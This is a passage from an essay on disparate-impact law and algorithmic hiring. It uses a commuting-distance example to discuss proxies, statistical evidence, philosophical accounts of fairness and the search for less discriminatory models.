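Of the 800 people, 360 both live near and stay, a share of 0.45. If living near and staying were unrelated, the share would be 0.625 × 0.70, or 0.4375, so the covariance is 0.0125. Within each group the covariance is zero, because near and far workers stay equally often. Group A is 0.125 above the average for living near and 0.10 above the average for staying, and group B is below both averages by the same amounts. The product of the two differences is 0.0125 for each group, so the differences between the groups account for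 the whole covariance.

An employer that hired only nearby people would see its retention rise from 70% to 72%. The whole gain would come from hiring fewer people from group B, who make up half of all workers but 40% of the nearby ones. The correlation between living nearby and staying is about 0.06, which becomes statistically significant at roughly 1,200 workers, so a large enough firm could report the rule as validated.

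In case two, 80% of the workers who live near and 60% of those who live far stay, and these rates are the same in both groups. Within each group, the covariance is the share living near, times the share living far, times the 20-point gap. That gives 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.0375 for group A and 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.05 for group B, an average of 0.044. The between-group part is only 0.003.

| | Case one | Case two |
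|---|---|---|
| Near workers who stay | 72% | 80% |
| Far workers who stay | 67% | 60% |
| Covariance within groups | 0 | 0.044 |
| Covariance between groups | 0.0125 | 0.003 |
| Total | 0.0125 | 0.047 |

In case two, group B stays slightly less often (70% against 75%) only because more of its members live far away, so the small between-group part of the correlation is not a sign of a proxy. The test for a proxy is whether any correlation remains within the groups.

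Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, gives an example from lending, where the law forbids refusing a loan because of marital status. A bank finds that a change of last name and the number of joint bank accounts together predict default. When its statistician adds marital status to the model, both lose all their predictive power, so they were proxies for divorce.

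Splitting the records by group rebuts Barocas and Selbst's argument in case one. A model can satisfy all four of their premises and still only detect the group, and the employer's own records are enough to show this. Their argument still holds in case two. Distance predicts resignations among people of the same group, so the employer would pass, but the rule would still turn away 200 people from group B and 100 from group A. This is the kind of model they call "too good", and an explanation makes it easier to defend. Challengers would have to argue that the benefit is too small to count as a necessity, or that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

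The method also cannot separate a feature from a group when the two overlap perfectly. In Zootopia, every herbivore in the sample has the same score, so the covariance within each species has to be zero. The figures would be the same if the score measured a real ability that every carnivore had and every herbivore lacked. No amount of data on those people would help, so the employer needs either different evidence or an explanation.

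### Whether the firm must know the cause

The employer in case two knows that distance predicts resignations in both groups, but it may not know why. Long commutes may wear people out, or people who plan to stay in a job may move closer to it.

A feature can predict an outcome well without causing it, as a falling barometer predicts a storm. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, make this objection to Grimmelmann and Westreich, who would presume that an unexplained feature is a proxy for group membership until the employer shows otherwise. A trait that nobody has thought of yet, and that has nothing to do with the group, might produce both the feature and the performance. Testing whether the feature predicts performance within each group handles this possibility better than demanding an explanation does. If officers who like one song do better among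 carnivores and also among herbivores, liking the song reflects something besides species, even if nobody can name it.

Causes are also hard to establish. To prove that distance makes people quit, an employer would have to change how far employees live from work and keep everything else the same. A firm that moves its premises comes close to running that experiment, but few firms move. Xiang (2021), who recommends causal methods to reconcile machine learning with discrimination law, concedes that the step from correlation to causation is difficult. She notes that the Supreme Court, in a 2015 housing case, required a "causal connection" between a decision process and the unequal outcome. Applied to the commuting rule, that requirement concerns whether the rule produces the disparity, which it plainly does, and not whether distance makes people quit.

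Still, knowing the cause helps a firm predict when a correlation will weaken and choose a better thing to measure. Suppose the cause is the length of the journey. An employer that knows this will expect the pattern to weaken when the city opens its new railway line, and it could have asked about travel time in the first place. Grimmelmann and Westreich similarly argue that if fast songs predict good policing because motivated officers like them, the department should measure motivation.

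Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, would require more than prediction within groups. She considers the present test circular for data mining, because a model built from correlations with the job is always "job related" in that sense. She would make the employer prove that the model is both statistically valid and "substantively meaningful".

Kim's standard of validity requires more than a good correlation. The employer would have to show that errors in the records, an unrepresentative sample or a badly chosen set of variables have not distorted the result. Under the ordinary approach, the challengers would have to find such faults themselves by tracing how someone assembled hundreds of thousands of entries from unrelated sources, and the vendor would probably call both the data and the model trade secrets. Kim would also have developers keep any data they have on race and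 sex, because without it nobody can check a model for bias. The Zootopia officer, for example, made his model harder to check when he deleted the species column.

Her first requirement addresses a weakness in the covariance split, which assumes the records are accurate and so would miss the supervisors who gave lower ratings to anyone leaving for the last bus. Her second requirement is harder to apply because someone must judge what the model measures and whether that has any proper connection with the job, and people can be wrong about both.

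### Invented explanations

Kim gives the example of a study which found that employees who had installed a new web browser stayed longer in their jobs than those who used the one that came with the computer. She thinks some unobserved trait may explain both, or that the pattern may be a coincidence. An executive at the company involved, however, said that installing a browser showed that a person was an informed consumer who made active choices. If the study had found that employees who kept the default browser stayed longer, he could have said that they were easier to please.

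Selbst and Barocas separate two problems that a rule like this can pose. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too many and too entangled for anyone to follow. It is nonintuitive if people can see the rule but cannot make sense of it. "Add points for a new browser" is clear but nonintuitive, so publishing it would not help anyone decide whether it was fair. They argue that lawyers who ask for an explanation of such a rule are asking for a story that fits what they already believe.

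Experts can sometimes judge a correlation by explaining it. One hospital model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Researchers who knew the field realised that this was because asthma patients went to hospital sooner and got more urgent treatment, so it would have been dangerous to treat them as low risk. But Selbst and Barocas ask what those experts would have made of a link between skin cancer and pneumonia deaths. They would have had no explanation for it, but the link could still have been real.

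In a well-known experiment, a model that was supposed to tell wolves from huskies turned out to rely on snow in the background. While writing their article, the two authors disagreed about which animal had appeared in the snow, and either version seemed to make sense.

An employer defending a lawsuit has a strong motive to find an explanation for a correlation, whether or not it is true, and can pay an expert to present it. One safeguard is to require an explanation that could turn out to be wrong. Suppose the employer says that workers who live far away quit sooner because long journeys wear them out. Then among workers who live equally far away, those with slow bus routes should quit sooner than those with fast trains, and distance should make no difference for staff who work from home. If the employer checks these predictions and they hold, it has evidence for its explanation. Saying only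 that nearby workers are "more committed" restates the correlation without explaining it.

Selbst and Barocas propose documentation instead. Developers would record which outcome they chose to predict, where the data came from, and which options they rejected and why. They would either publish this record as an impact statement or keep it for a court to examine. Recording reasons before a dispute makes it harder to invent them afterward. But careful people can still build a proxy, so documentation could not replace a check within groups. Employers also have little to gain from documenting their choices, because *El* lets them defend a policy that they chose carelessly.

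### Mixed cases

Most real features will fall between the two commuting cases. Suppose that in group A 80% of near workers and 70% of far workers stay, while in group B the figures are 65% and 55%. Across both groups, 74% of near workers and 60% of far workers stay, a gap of 14 points, but within each group the gap is 10 points. Two thirds of the covariance between distance and staying lies within the groups, so distance is partly a predictor of staying and partly a proxy for group.

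Banning the feature would throw away a real 10-point difference, and allowing it on the employer's figures would credit it with four points that come from group membership. Sensibly, the employer should be able to claim the 10 points but have to argue that they justify the harm. That leaves open how large a difference is enough. Barocas and Selbst told the EEOC that there is no obvious way to decide when a feature is relevant enough to outweigh its correlation with a protected group. Fagan suggests that lawmakers could cap how much of a model's predictive power may come from proxies, and adjust the caps as courts and developers learn more. A cap would at least be predictable, though any number would be arbitrary at first.

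An average across groups can also mislead. If 80% of near workers and 60% of far workers in group A stay, but 70% of group B stay wherever they live, the within-group part is still positive, at about 0.019, but all of it comes from group A. The employer would reject 200 people from group B because of a pattern that does not exist among them. Barocas and Selbst warn of a similar problem when one group dominates the records, since a model will learn what predicts success in the larger group. An employer should therefore have to show that a feature predicts within each group, not just on average.

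Testing whether a single feature predicts well within each group takes an afternoon. A model with thousands of features is harder to test, and Gillis and Spiess (2019) point out in *Big Data and Discrimination* that many machine-learning methods give no general answer as to which variables matter. The employer can still test the final score as if it were a single feature. But a score that combines a typing test with a postcode might predict well within every group because of the typing test, while the postcode only lowered group B's scores. To find out, the developer has to retrain the model without the postcode and see whether its forecasts within each group get worse.

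## Whether it is fair to judge a person by statistical evidence

Suppose the employer's records match case two, in which 80% of nearby workers and 60% of distant ones stay for a year, whichever group they belong to. Ruth, an applicant from group B, lives 14 miles from the site, so the employer rejects her. Its figures are sound, but most people who live as far away as she does would have stayed, and the employer has considered nothing that Ruth herself has done. Philosophers disagree about whether this treats her unfairly and, if it does, why. Their answers bear on how much a firm should have to prove.

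### Schauer's defence of generalising

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer thought that people distrust generalisations more than they should. His *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001) starts from a real lawsuit. One night in January 1941, a bus forced Betty Smith's car off the road in Winthrop, Massachusetts. She could describe it only as "a great, big, long wide affair". She sued Rapid Transit, the only company licensed to run buses on that route, and produced its timetable for that night. Because it was a civil case, she only had to show that her claim was more likely than not. The trial judge still refused to let a jury decide it, and the state's highest court agreed, because a private or chartered bus might have been passing. The court conceded that the "mathematical chances" perhaps favoured Smith, but it wanted direct evidence.

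Schauer replies that direct evidence is often worse. If Smith had claimed to read "Rapid Transit" on the bus from 300 feet away, on a foggy night and without her glasses, the same court would almost certainly have let the jury hear her. He borrows an example from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In a town where 85% of taxis are green and 15% are blue, a witness who is right 80% of the time says that a blue taxi caused an accident. In 100 such accidents, she would correctly call 12 of the 15 blue taxis blue and wrongly call 17 of the 85 green ones blue. So when she says "blue", the taxi is green 17 times out of 29 (59%).

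Schauer also doubts that any evidence avoids generalising. A blind passenger might testify that a vehicle was a bus because most similar sounds he had heard came from buses. Sighted witnesses rely on experience in the same way without noticing. He concludes that "all evidence is in the final analysis probabilistic", and that the evidence people call individual differs from statistics only in degree.

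An interviewer who rejects Ruth because she seems restless is also generalising from other restless people. The correlation between distance and staying in case two is about 0.22, while Sackett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.19 between unstructured interviews and job performance. The comparison is rough because the outcomes differ, but the employer would not obviously judge Ruth better by interviewing her.

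Schauer defends only generalisations that are "non-spurious", meaning that members of the class have the trait more often than other people. This condition is weak enough that case one meets it: 33% of distant workers leave, compared with 28% of nearby ones, although distance makes no difference within either group. Schauer's defence therefore seems to cover both cases. It supports a lenient second step in the legal test, where a real correlation is enough. But a true generalisation may not be worth using. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* cites Schauer for the point that fairness sometimes requires people to ignore real differences, as airports do when they screen every passenger's bags.

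People also adapt to generalisations. *Stop and search the whole gang*, a Times Higher Education review of Schauer's later book, pointed out that terrorists could respond to a profile that targets young men by recruiting older women. Ruth could likewise give her sister's address, and if enough applicants did the same, the correlation would weaken.

### Evidence that depends on the facts

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 bought tickets and 501 sneaked in. If the organisers sue any one spectator, their claim is more likely than not to be true, but Cohen thought a verdict against that person would be profoundly unjust. Schauer attributes part of the puzzle to the all-or-nothing way in which courts decide. A statistician would instead collect about half the price of a ticket from everyone. Employers face the same difficulty because they must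 either hire an applicant or not.

Other philosophers think statistical evidence itself is defective. The puzzle remains even when the numbers are more extreme. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) describes a stadium where only ten of the 1,000 spectators bought tickets. Convicting John, a spectator, on that figure alone seems wrong, but convicting him on a video of him climbing the fence seems fine, even if videos mislead just as often as the statistics do.

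Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that individualised evidence must be causally connected, in an appropriate way, to the fact it supports. The video shows John on the fence because he climbed it, whereas the ticket count would be almost the same whatever he did. Evidence can also help to cause the fact, as a motive helps to cause a crime. Hiring evidence has to be of this second kind, because Ruth has not yet quit, so her quitting cannot have caused the evidence.

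On this view, the reason for the correlation matters. If long journeys wear people out, Ruth's 14-mile journey affects her chance of leaving, and the employer in case two has individualised evidence about her. In case one, her address does not affect whether she leaves. A judge who adopted Thomson's standard would make the second step stricter by requiring the firm to show that the feature helps cause the outcome, which few firms could do. Enoch and his co-authors object that she relies on a causal theory of knowledge that hardly any philosophers still accept.

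Their own account begins with two lotteries. In the first, you hold a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and the organisers have drawn the winner but not announced it. You very probably lost, but you don't know that you did. In the second, which is smaller, you see in the newspaper that other numbers won. Allowing for misprints, the chance that you won is again one in a million, but this time you know that you lost, because the newspaper would probably have printed your numbers if you had won. They call a belief sensitive if the believer would most probably not have held it if it had been false. A verdict against John based on the ticket count is insensitive, because the court would have convicted him even if he had bought a ticket.

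The employer's judgment about Ruth is insensitive in both cases. If she had been the sort of worker who stays, she would still have lived 14 miles away, and the employer would have rejected her. This is true even if distance causes workers to quit. A work sample is more sensitive, because an applicant who could do the job would probably have done well on it. Enoch and his co-authors add that mistakes based on statistics do not call for an explanation. If a witness names the wrong company, people want to know what went wrong. The employer already expects that 60% of the applicants it rejects for distance would have stayed, so nobody would investigate Ruth's case.

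The same paper argues that courts should not exclude evidence for being insensitive. It asks readers to choose between two legal systems for their children. System A convicts only on evidence that can support knowledge, while System B drops that requirement but convicts fewer innocent people. The paper concludes that choosing A would be a kind of fetishism, and *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, by the same authors, makes the point again. A law review article, *Statistical Evidence* (2022), argues that reasons for belief unrelated to accuracy do not neatly show that statistics are insufficient for legal liability. This concern for accuracy is a strong argument against applying a sensitivity requirement directly to hiring, since an employer that replaced distance with a sensitive but less accurate test would turn away more good workers.

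Enoch and colleagues instead defend an argument about incentives, adapted from Chris Sanchirico's work on character evidence. If courts convict on the ticket count, and John knows that 98% of the crowd have sneaked in, he has no reason to buy a ticket, because they will convict him either way. The argument also applies to hiring, perhaps more cleanly than the one about knowledge. Ruth cannot improve her chances under the 10-mile rule by becoming a more reliable worker. An employer that looked at whether she had stayed in earlier jobs would give her a reason to stay in them. The incentive argument would fit the third step of the legal test, as a reason to prefer an alternative based on conduct, and it applies equally to both commuting cases.

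*Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (2026), a newer reply to Schauer, accepts his main point that all evidence relies on generalisations and that none can pick out one person uniquely. It argues that a profile still does not count towards guilt, because it is not specific to the case. This argument is harder to apply to a forecast that Ruth will resign, because a past crime may have left traces but a resignation that has not happened has left none.

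### Treating people as individuals

Ruth might say that the employer failed to treat her as an individual. If she means that it generalised about her, Schauer's answer is that every employer does that. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, accepts that people may generalise and bases the complaint on autonomy, a person's capacity to shape her own life. On his account, a decision-maker must give reasonable weight to the available evidence of how she has used that capacity, and must not treat her choices as if her group membership had already determined them.

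For example, suppose that half the distant applicants in case two have kept an earlier job with a long commute for at least two years. Of these, 80% would stay, compared with 40% of the other half. Ruth is in the first half, and the employer has her work history. If it ignores that history, it fails Eidelson's first demand. If it uses the history, it is still generalising, and a fifth of the people it then hires will leave. Some philosophers think individual treatment can mean only this finer generalisation. Eidelson's account differs by also considering what the evidence is about. If blood type had split the distant applicants into the same 80% and 40%, using it would have improved accuracy just as much, but the employer would have learned nothing about what Ruth had chosen to do. Liu and Liang (2021) go further, defending the view that respect for individuality requires individualised evidence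 against critics who see no fundamental difference between such evidence and statistics.

Eidelson's view would tighten the second step by adding a duty to look at the applicant's own record. That duty would have helped Douglas El, the dismissed SEPTA driver, by making his employer weigh what he had done since his conviction. But it would help a distant applicant from group A just as much as Ruth. The view explains what is wrong with a blanket rule, but not why the law should treat the rule as more serious when it falls harder on one group.

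Group membership matters again when one counts only the reliable workers. In case two, 300 people in group A and 280 in group B would stay for a year if hired. The rule turns away 60 (20%) of those in group A and 120 (43%) of those in group B. A reliable person in group B is therefore about twice as likely as one in group A to lose the job because of an address she shares with less reliable people. Grant (2023), as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this kind of problem "evidentiary unfairness". Disadvantaged people who are good risks find it harder to prove that they are, because they have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes.

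*Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026) separates this question from whether the procedure discriminates. It counts a procedure as non-discriminatory if its predictions are equally reliable for each group. Case one fails because 80% of the nearby workers in group A stay but only 60% of those in group B. Case two passes, with 80% in both. The paper treats the unequal loss of reliable applicants as a question of distributive justice, meaning how society should share out jobs and other goods. This division agrees with the check within groups on the two commuting cases, but the distinction may not matter to an applicant who loses the job.

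### Making an old injustice worse

Deborah Hellman, a legal philosopher, thinks the history behind a feature matters even when the feature predicts accurately. In her account, people compound an injustice when they take the injustice, or its immediate effects, as their reason for acting and so make the victim worse off. *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2017) traces the idea to a 1969 ruling against a paper company's seniority system, which kept Black workers out of better-paid jobs much as Lorillard's did. *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2020) extends it to prediction.

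Hellman's first example is Amy, whose partner abused her. Women in her position are more likely to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that sets accurate prices will charge her more, and the abuse will cost her money as well. Another example is Aliyah, who went to an underfunded school and lacks the skills that employers want. An employer that rejects her is responding to her lack of skills and not to the injustice, but Hellman thinks it still bears some responsibility for extending the harm. As with the models that Barocas and Selbst call "too good", more accurate data would not solve the problem, because the records already describe Aliyah correctly.

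For the commuting rule, the argument goes as follows:

1. Past discrimination in housing is the reason, or part of the reason, why group B lives farther out.
2. An employer that rejects people for distance acts on an effect of that discrimination and makes its victims worse off.
3. That is a moral reason against the rule, though other reasons may outweigh it.

The first premise will often be hard to prove. Hellman answers that people must act on the best evidence they have, and that the reason not to compound an injustice weakens as the injustice becomes less likely. That answer may work for a group, but it can fail for an individual. Ruth may have moved out of the city because she wanted a garden, in which case rejecting her would not compound an injustice.

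Eidelson (2021) disputes the second premise in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*. Suppose a state uses a personality test to decide which prisoners to release early, and one prisoner scores badly because he was abused as a child. The state would use the test even in a world without child abuse, so Eidelson thinks it isn't exploiting the abuse in any sense. He thinks the state owes this prisoner the same as any other prisoner who is equally badly off, equally responsible for his situation and equally dangerous. Hellman replied that her intuitions simply differ from Eidelson's.

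Eidelson's objection separates the two commuting cases well. In case two, distance would predict resignations even in a city that had never had segregated housing, so the employer is not relying on the injustice. In case one, if managers drive group B out by giving its members the worst shifts, distance predicts resignations only because of that injustice. The employer also committed the wrong, which makes it more culpable than Amy's insurer. Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen argued in *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect* (2025) that some algorithmic discrimination by proxy belongs to a third kind, neither direct nor indirect. Case one may be an example, since the rule never mentions the group but works only by tracking it.

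On the third premise, Hellman concedes that her duty may change the decision only for people just below the cutoff. Suppose each resignation costs the employer in case two $5,000. A nearby worker then costs it an expected $1,000 and a distant one $2,000. Hiring Ruth costs $1,000 more on average, and the employer has to decide whether avoiding the harm is worth that. In case one, two applicants from the same group cost the same wherever they live, so there is no extra cost to weigh against the harm.

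Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* that Hellman's duty is appealing partly because of another duty, which he calls the proportionality duty. He thinks the proportionality duty fully explains the wrong whenever someone compounds an injustice without disrespect. In an earlier manuscript he contrasted Hellman's duty with one "not to cause additional harms to the unjustly worse off". That duty would protect Ruth even if her address had nothing to do with any past wrong, as long as she was unjustly worse off in some other way.

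Of all these views, Hellman's comes closest to justifying the legal test as it stands. She reads business necessity as a way to reject policies that compound injustice without a good enough reason. Her account would make the second step stricter, because the employer's benefit would have to be large enough to justify the harm, not just real. But it does not fit every case the law covers. The women whom the prison in *Dothard* rejected for being too short were not short because of an earlier injustice, so the height rule compounded none, yet the Supreme Court struck it down.

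Eidelson's alternative does cover *Dothard*. He argues that inequality does special damage when it follows race or sex. Employers use the visible trait as a shortcut, people who expect rejection have less reason to acquire skills, and employers then find fewer skills among them. Practices that reinforce such a pattern are objectionable even if accurate, and even if the pattern arose innocently. His argument justifies the first step, which looks only at the effect on the group, better than Hellman's account does. It also means that both commuting rules need defending, whatever the history of the city. But the argument depends on consequences, so if relaxing a bank's lending criteria left many Black borrowers bankrupt, Eidelson would favour the original criteria, even though they produced the larger disparity.

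### Moral stakes and the evidence needed for belief

The historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at his club in Washington when a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Nearly all the other Black people in the building worked there. *The rational impermissibility of accepting racial generalizations* points out that her evidence could have been arbitrarily strong, since adding more Black staff would raise the probability that he was one of them. Schauer and others would say that her assumption was rational, even if it was morally wrong. A rival view, moral encroachment, is that the evidence a belief needs depends partly on the moral stakes, so a belief that could wrong someone needs more.

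A summary published by Philosophie.ch (2022) describes two related accounts. On the first, statistics can justify a degree of confidence but not outright belief, though they may be good enough when the moral stakes are low. On the second, the person being judged might always be an exception, and there is a moral reason to take that possibility seriously. In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) apply this concern to algorithms. They argue that people who rely on uncertain predictions must avoid "doxastic negligence", or carelessness in forming beliefs, when the moral risk is high.

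Evidentialists, who hold that only evidence can justify a belief, answer that this confuses reasons for acting with reasons for believing. The risk of humiliating Franklin was an excellent reason not to hand him the coat check, but it did not change the odds that he was on the staff. Employers pose a further problem for moral encroachment, because they don't need beliefs to make decisions. The commuting employer acts on an estimated 40% chance that Ruth will quit, without believing that she will. Raising the standard for belief would not change its decision, so the higher standard has to apply to the decision itself, which makes the view hard to distinguish from ordinary weighing of consequences.

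In that form, it would tighten the second step by requiring stronger evidence for rules that do more harm. The Uniform Guidelines similarly call for close review of a test that combines a low validity coefficient with a large adverse impact. In case one, the rule would fail any threshold above zero, because distance predicts nothing within either group. In case two, the 20-point gap might be enough to justify a rule that excluded a few people, but not one that turned away half of group B.

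Often, however, both sides have something to lose. In *El*, SEPTA needed less evidence because its passengers were vulnerable. If the judges had given equal weight to what El stood to lose, they might have required more. The comparison is easier for the commuting employer, which has only the cost of extra resignations to weigh against the jobs it denies to 120 people in group B who would have stayed.

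## Less discriminatory alternatives and how to search for them

If a judge accepts the commuting employer's figures from case two, the employer passes the second step, but the rejected applicants can still win at the third with a less discriminatory alternative.

They find a candidate on the application form. The 800 people in the employer's records had also stated which shifts they could work. If the employer had selected only those who could work both early and late shifts, it would have chosen a different 500:

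| | Distance rule | Shift questions |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 300 of 400 (75%) | 272 of 400 (68%) |
| Selected from group B | 200 of 400 (50%) | 228 of 400 (57%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Stayed a year | 400 of 500 | 400 of 500 |

The shift questions meet the four-fifths rule, and the employer loses no more workers. Whether the applicants win depends partly on the legal wording of the third step.

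### Four versions of the third step

In *Albemarle*, the Supreme Court wrote that workers could still win by showing that other tests "would also serve the employer's legitimate interest" without a similar racial effect. It did not specify how well the other tests had to serve that interest. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) traces how judges and agencies have tried to define that standard.

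In *Watson*, four justices wrote that an alternative had to be "equally as effective", taking into account its cost and other burdens. The *Wards Cove* majority adopted this view a year later. Congress then restored the law as it stood the day before *Wards Cove*, but that law was unclear on this point, because only four justices had backed the standard in *Watson* and earlier decisions hardly discussed it. Black and colleagues think Congress in effect rejected "equally effective", so a comparable alternative is enough. Some lower courts agree, and others still require equal effectiveness.

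Title VII also makes the employer liable only if it "refuses to adopt" the alternative. An employer that first hears of the shift questions from the applicants' lawyer could adopt them at once and argue that it never refused.

Under a 2013 rule from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), challengers win if the firm's interest "could be served by another practice that has a less discriminatory effect". HUD rejected the stricter wording "equally effective" because many housing practices are hard to measure. In 2020 it tried to require an equally effective alternative that did not impose materially greater costs, but a federal court blocked the change. HUD restored the 2013 wording in 2023.

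State law can also differ. *Disparate Impact*, a standard instruction in the California Civil Jury Instructions dating from 2003, requires workers to prove that an alternative would have accomplished the business purpose "equally well" with less adverse impact. Its drafters knew of no published decision on whether workers in California must also prove that the employer refused to adopt the alternative.

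All four versions would probably accept shift questions that kept 400 workers, subject to cost and refusal. They diverge if the questions had kept only 390. HUD's rule does not cover employers, but its wording makes a useful comparison:

| Version | How well the alternative must work | Must the firm refuse it? | Is 390 instead of 400 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wards Cove* | Equally effective, counting cost | Yes | Probably not |
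| Title VII since 1991 | Disputed | Yes | Yes, if "comparable" is the test |
| HUD, 2013 and 2023 | It must serve the firm's interest | No | Probably |
| California Civil Jury Instructions | Equally well | Unsettled | Probably not |

### When an alternative costs more

At $5,000 for each resignation, the ten extra departures would cost the employer $50,000. The law gives no formula for weighing that cost against the 28 more people from group B whom the shift questions select. The *Lorillard* judges accepted that an employer may have to bear some extra administrative costs, and they refused to treat the expense of changing a practice as a reason to keep it. In a decision also from 1971, the EEOC thought that an employer must bear more expense when the impact is larger. But courts have rejected expensive alternatives, particularly when nobody could show that they would reduce the disparity.

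In 2021, a federal regulator of housing finance gave the example of a mortgage approval model in which one factor greatly reduces the approval rate for Black borrowers but only marginally improves the forecasts. The regulator would treat continued use of that factor as a violation, because the same model without it is a less discriminatory alternative.

### Many models with the same accuracy

The distance rule and the shift questions are equally accurate, but they make mistakes about different people. Each is right about 400 of the 500 people it selects and 120 of the 300 it rejects, or 65% overall.

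For most forecasting problems, many models are equally accurate but disagree about individuals. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. Black and colleagues give the example of a model that is wrong about one person in ten. Ten different models fit that description, each wrong about a different person. With 100 people and ten mistakes, there are about 17 trillion ways to distribute the mistakes, and some of them bring the groups' selection rates closer together. Only a perfect model has no mistakes to redistribute. Black and colleagues conclude that when a model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate model with a smaller disparate impact "almost always exists".

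Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out when there is no more room for a less discriminatory alternative. They score a model by the share of good candidates it selects minus a weighted share of the bad candidates it selects, where the weight reflects how costly bad selections are. With a weight of one, a perfect model scores 1. The distance rule selects 400 of the 580 people who stay and 100 of the 220 who leave, so it scores 0.69 − 0.45, or about 0.24.

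Even a perfect model would leave a gap, because 75% of group A stay and only 70% of group B. To close it, the employer could reject 20 people from group A who would have stayed or accept 20 from group B who would have left. The first choice lowers the score less:

Highest score with equal selection rates = 1 − min(400/580, 400/220) × (0.75 − 0.70) ≈ 0.97

An employer whose model scored above 0.97 could truthfully claim that equal selection rates would make it less accurate. The distance rule scores 0.24, far below that threshold.

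This calculation relies on hindsight, though. It covers every way of sorting 800 people whose outcomes are already known, including ways that no application form could produce. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge this. Their result refutes the claim that no alternative can exist, but it doesn't show that anyone could find one.

Experiments with trained models are better evidence. Black and colleagues rely on work by Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, who generated a range of models by randomising part of the development process. Some of these models came within 1% of the original's accuracy while reducing the gap in selection rates between racial groups by more than 10%. The models assessed criminal risk, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to hiring.

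Developers are unlikely to get a less discriminatory alternative by chance. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) compared models drawn at random from a set of nearly equal accuracy with the fairest model in the set, and found the random ones much less fair. Their set includes models that ordinary training might never produce, so the comparison probably overstates how much fairness a firm could gain by searching.

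### A duty to search

Black and colleagues apply multiplicity to the second step, where a firm has to show that its practice is necessary. They argue that if a modest search would have found a model that works as well and excludes fewer people from one group, the firm's own model was not necessary. They would therefore make the firm prove that it searched reasonably before using its model. Challengers could still win at the third step with an alternative that the firm had missed. No court had considered this argument when Black and colleagues wrote.

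Their proposal seems to shift a burden that the law places on challengers. HUD placed it on them in 2013 so that neither side would have to prove a negative. But judges have sometimes asked employers about alternatives too. The court in *Lorillard* did, and in *Bradley v. Pizzaco of Nebraska* (1993) the Eighth Circuit considered a ban on beards for delivery drivers. The ban excluded more Black men because they more often have a skin condition that makes shaving difficult or impossible. The court held that the company had to prove it had no effective alternative, and found that it could easily have made a medical exception. The Uniform Guidelines also expect an employer to investigate alternatives when it validates a test.

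The main obstacle to a duty to search for less discriminatory alternatives is the wording of the 1991 Act. It treats a failure to show business necessity and the existence of an alternative practice as separate ways to establish liability, and it leaves the complaining party to prove the second. The practical case for the duty is stronger, because developers already compare many candidate models, while a rejected applicant usually has neither the model nor the data.

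*Applying Old Rules to New Tools* starts from the same fact, that nobody can be sure of finding the least discriminatory model, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that penalising an employer for missing that model is unfair, and that the employer should be liable for the past only if it "actually considered and rejected" a better one. The EEOC's 2023 guidance similarly warned that a firm might be liable for failing to adopt an alternative it had considered during development. Such a rule would protect firms that never looked for alternatives, and Black and colleagues want to remove that incentive not to look.

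They would judge whether a search was reasonable by its cost, the best practice in the industry and the severity of the disparity. A firm could not defend itself by citing money already spent on a model it should never have used. The number of searches can change the result. FairPlay, a company that tests lenders' models, found no suitable alternative in 100 searches but found some in 300.

A firm might object that the best alternative is too hard to compute. Laufer and colleagues proved that deciding whether any better model exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They also proved that a firm with full information about its applicants can efficiently get as close to the best model as it likes. If the law ignores tiny improvements, such a firm is safe once it is close enough. Real firms have only samples of applicants, so the second result helps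 them less.

### The steps of a search

A search for a less discriminatory model follows the ordinary process of building one, with a few additions:

1. Choose the outcome to forecast and the measure of performance, and record the reasons. In research on the US tax authority, changing the outcome from whether people had underreported their taxes to how much they had underreported moved audits away from Black and lower-income taxpayers.
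2. Set the tolerance, which is how much performance a model may lose and still count as equal. Dai and colleagues advise using the largest loss that the business can accept, because the number of candidate models grows very quickly with the tolerance. They add that in large datasets, the average candidate uses up all of it.
3. Divide the records into three sets, one for training, one for comparing models and one for a final check. Collect or estimate each person's group so that the gaps can be measured.
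4. Vary the features. Ten features can form 1,023 combinations and 20 can form more than a million, so developers use automated methods that try the promising ones first.
5. Vary the training, either by changing the model's settings or by adding a fairness constraint, as below.
6. Compare the candidates on the second set. Discard any outside the tolerance and choose the one with the smallest gap.
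7. Measure the chosen model on the third set. The smallest of 100 gaps is partly a matter of luck, so it will usually look larger on new records.

A fairness constraint changes what the model learns to minimise:

Total penalty = forecasting error + λ × gap between the groups' selection rates

When λ is zero, the gap has no effect on training. Raising λ produces a series of models with smaller gaps and usually larger errors. Lawyers disagree about whether this is lawful, because training then uses group membership. The other methods need that information only for testing.

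The commuting employer's search is tiny. It has two features, so it can try distance, shift availability, or both.

### What a simple search finds

Laufer and colleagues tested a basic search, with no fairness constraint, on two datasets. In Adult, the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. German Credit concerns creditworthiness. The researchers made 10,000 versions of each model, either by retraining it on random samples of the same records or by changing the random numbers that training starts from. Then they repeatedly drew up to 100 versions, chose the one with the smallest gap between groups on one set of records, and measured its gap on another.

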